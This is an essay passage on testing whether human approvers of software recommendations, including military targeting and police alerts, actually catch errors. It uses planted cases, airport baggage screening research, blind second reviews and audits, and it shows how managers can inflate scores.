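A refusal rate becomes informative once the organisation knows how many recommendations are wrong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 are wrong, or 10 percent, and approvers refuse 1 percent, or ten cases. Even if all ten refusals are correct, the approvers have caught only a tenth of the errors and let 90 through. Whenever the refusal rate is below the error rate, the limit is:

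largest possible share of errors caught = refusal rate ÷ error rate

Review times help explain the result. If the approvers spent 20 seconds on each case, they probably didn't look for errors. If they spent 12 minutes reading each one and still let 90 errors through, the cause may be a misleading summary, poor training or pressure to approve.

A refusal rate that matches the error rate does not prove that an approver is judging cases well. If 100 of 1,000 cases contain errors, an approver who refuses every tenth case without reading it will refuse 100 cases but catch only about ten of the errors.

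The error rate has to come from people who have plenty of time to check a random sample of recommendations. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did this and found that 10 percent of Lavender's selections were wrong. If the sample shows only that the true error rate is somewhere from 7 to 13 percent, approvers who refuse 1 percent of recommendations catch at most 8 to 14 percent of the errors. The organisation also needs a new sample whenever someone changes the software or its cut-off score.

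### A test with planted cases

This calculation gives only an upper limit. To measure what approvers actually catch, an organisation can give them planted cases, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong.

1. Write wrong cases that look right. A good starting point is a real file from the past with one decisive fact changed. The suspect's phone now belongs to his brother, for example, or the satellite image is older than the school on the site. For police who review gunshot alerts, the planted case could be a recording of fireworks. The set should include faults that bear on each of the six questions a review must answer.
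2. Ask experienced people to read all the files without a time limit and without knowing which are wrong. If they approve a planted case, it is too hard or isn't really wrong, and someone should rewrite it. The set also needs sound cases with harmless changes, so that signs of editing don't give the wrong ones away.
3. Keep the test away from real weapons and patrols. An exercise is safest. In a live queue, a separate system must block any use of force in a planted case, even if the approver says yes and everyone further down the chain believes it. Staff should test this block before each trial. If they can't guarantee that it works, they should use only exercises.
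4. Vary the load. At 5, 20 and 60 cases an hour, approvers have 12 minutes, three minutes and one minute per case. Each load should get a random share of the cases, and approvers should work at different loads on different days, since people may keep hurrying after a rushed session.
5. Plot the share of planted cases caught against the minutes per case, and record how many sound cases the approvers refused.

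The results might look like this invented example, with 60 planted cases at each load.

| Cases an hour | Minutes per case | Planted cases caught | Share caught | Sound cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 48 of 60 | 80%, give or take 10 points | 6% |
| 20 | 3 | 30 of 60 | 50%, give or take 13 points | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 12 of 60 | 20%, give or take 10 points | 4% |

The margins come from the usual formula for a 95 percent range:

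margin = 1.96 × √(share caught × (1 − share caught) ÷ number of planted cases)

When approvers catch 30 of 60 planted cases, the true share they would catch could be anywhere from about 37 to 63 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 80 to 50 percent, but it could easily explain a fall from 50 to 45 percent. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many planted cases.

In this example, approvers catch many more errors with 12 minutes per case than with three. If 10 percent of 1,000 real recommendations were wrong, they would approve about 20 wrong ones with 12 minutes each and 50 with three. If the share of errors caught levelled off after eight minutes, the organisation could plan for eight. If approvers caught few errors even with 12 minutes, it should look at the summaries and the training before adding more time. If they caught nearly everything in one minute, and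 the planted cases were hard enough, this would be good evidence that short reviews by these approvers are safe for cases of that kind.

If one case in ten is planted, the whole test takes 1,800 cases and 160 hours of approvers' time, or eight hours each for a team of 20.

### False bombs in airport luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners in this way for at least two decades. A system called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener spots it. When the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

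Airport screeners catch most of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a hit rate of 88 percent at a European airport and rates of about 80 to 90 percent in earlier studies.

These scores seem to reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted their performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so the link may not hold everywhere.

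A score is of little use for judging a screener until that person has seen many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was noise. They write that scores with consequences for the individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

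At this airport, 2.9 percent of the bags contained a planted image, so a screener saw 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. An approver who spends 12 minutes on each case and has five productive hours a day would need 138 working days to review that many cases. A test of approvers can therefore show whether a team's working conditions allow good decisions much sooner than it can show whether one member is careless.

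Planted images also show how workload affects screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study at working checkpoints in which the hit rate under high workload dropped by 2 percent after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. This decline may not happen in every job. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, researchers who mixed simulated data into live air traffic found none among 16 radar operators. An organisation could check its own approvers by comparing the share of planted cases they catch early and late in a shift.

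The airport hit rates are not evidence of how many wrong recommendations approvers would catch, because looking for a flaw in an argument is a different task from the screener's task of looking for an object in a picture.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

In baggage screening and other visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is worrying for anyone whose software is rarely wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of cases containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

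Many later experiments found the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). When targets were rare, people became less willing to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

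For an approver, the rare target is a wrong recommendation. If approvers behaved like the people in the 2005 experiment, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would miss 35 of the 500 errors made by software that is wrong 50 percent of the time, and three of the 10 errors made by software that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The better software still leads to far fewer wrong strikes, but each remaining error is about four times as likely to get past the approver.

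Approvers of force may be less prone to this than people in the laboratory, because they often get little feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because people came to expect nothing after hundreds of messages confirming that nothing was there. In an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more things as the rare kind. Visual search experiments alone therefore can't show whether approvers will identify too few cases as the rare kind or too many.

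The finding still matters when organisations design a planted-case test. If half the cases in an exercise are wrong, approvers will soon expect errors and may catch more than they would at work. The share of wrong cases should therefore be close to the real error rate. When that rate is 1 percent, a test with 60 planted errors needs 6,000 cases, more than most organisations could run. They could make 10 percent of the cases wrong instead and treat the measured detection rate as a probable overestimate.

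Planted cases may also help approvers find real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T among Ls. Scattering 50 planted Ts among 250 ordinary displays, and telling the students afterwards where each planted T had been, helped them find more of the real Ts. But when the students looked for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter had been planted. If every planted case has a wrong address, approvers may likewise get better at spotting only wrong addresses.

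Other remedies were less effective. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which making people wait before answering did not remove the effect. This is another reason to doubt that a locked "approve" button would make approvers more careful. Video-recording people improved their searches overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

### Blind second reviews

Planted cases contain only the mistakes that their writers thought of. An organisation can look for other mistakes by giving a random sample of real cases to a second reviewer, who has plenty of time and doesn't know what the approver decided or what happened afterwards.

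The sample should include refusals as well as approvals. Suppose approvers refuse 20 out of 1,000 recommendations. Second reviewers read all 20 and agree with 15 of the refusals. They also read 200 of the 980 approved cases and would have refused 16 of them, or 8 percent. If that rate holds for all 980, the approvers missed about 78 wrong recommendations and caught 15, or 16 percent of the total. Because the sample is small, the share they caught could be anywhere from about 11 to 28 percent, but even 28 percent is low enough to show that the review isn't working.

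The calculation assumes the second reviewers are right. They may share the approver's mistakes, and some cases are close enough for careful people to disagree. A third person should therefore review the disagreements without knowing who made which decision.

Second reviews may be a better use of time than planted cases if the aim is to catch more errors rather than count them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. But Becker and colleagues note that the evidence on two readers is also mixed, and in some experiments two readers missed rare targets as often as one did.

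### Random audits

De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits for warrants, which could take two forms. In one, a second judge reviews all of a colleague's decisions live during a randomly chosen hour. In the other, judges review some of their past decisions with other judges, police, prosecutors and perhaps defence lawyers. A military version could bring together approvers, analysts, a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm.

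The researchers argue that people take more care when someone may check their work, but the studies they cite are mostly about taxpayers. A live audit also shows how someone works while a colleague is watching. Review times in the log can show how much difference that makes. If an approver takes nine minutes per case in the audited hour and two minutes on similar cases in the hours around it, the audit has measured what the approver can do rather than what they usually do.

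### When approvers recognise the planted cases

Airport screeners in the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 34 percent of the planted images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These giveaways seem to have only a small effect on scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent without the most telling flaw, a threat at an odd angle to everything else in the bag.

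Covert tests in the United States had a more serious problem, because their results seem to have been too good. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hired a contractor to repeat its own staff's tests at 40 airports. Screening officers did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said it was hard to find people the screeners wouldn't recognize to play the passengers. The gap between the two sets of scores later narrowed, but the scores are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

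An approver who has learned to recognize planted cases catches a rising share of them, while blind second reviews find as many wrong approvals as before. The share then drops sharply when outsiders supply new cases. The log may also show the approver refusing planted cases without opening the page that contains the error.

### When managers improve the score

Managers can raise a team's score without improving its reviews, for instance by choosing easier cases or running the test on quiet shifts. They can also misuse the routine maintenance of test cases. TSA replaces planted images that nearly everyone catches and reassesses those that many people miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. A manager who instead kept the easy cases and removed the hard ones would get a better score from the same approvers.

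A test that uses planted cases may be unreliable if the catch rate stays near 100 percent at every workload, the planted cases cluster in slow hours, or results are missing. Nearly 14 percent of US airports sent TSA no planted-image data in the 2013 fiscal year. The agency blamed incompatible software and old machines that couldn't upload results automatically. That may well be true, but the data would also be missing if a manager were hiding bad results.

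A target refusal rate causes a different distortion. If superiors want approvers to refuse 5 percent of cases, the rate will settle near 5 percent whether the recommendations get better or worse, possibly with a burst of refusals at the end of each month. Second reviewers will then find that many of the refused recommendations were sound.

### When refusing has a price

Approvers may recognise a wrong case and approve it anyway, because the last person who refused one had to explain it to an angry commander. The clearest sign is that they refuse more wrong cases in exercises, where refusing has no consequences, than in the live queue. If approvers refuse 70 percent of planted wrong cases in an exercise and 30 percent of similar ones in the live queue, at the same load and with the same share of wrong cases, they can find errors but aren't using that skill or aren't acting on what they find.

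When approvers catch fewer wrong cases, their refusals of sound cases help show whether they are afraid to refuse or short of time. Approvers who have become afraid to refuse will also turn down fewer sound cases, while those who no longer have time to tell sound cases from wrong ones will refuse about as many sound ones as before.

A drop in refusals in the week after a reprimand or a transfer can also be a sign that approvers fear being punished for refusing. Requests for more information and expired cases may rise at the same time, and refused cases may be resubmitted unchanged to a colleague who approves them. Giving these approvers more time per case would change little, since they can already tell which cases are wrong.
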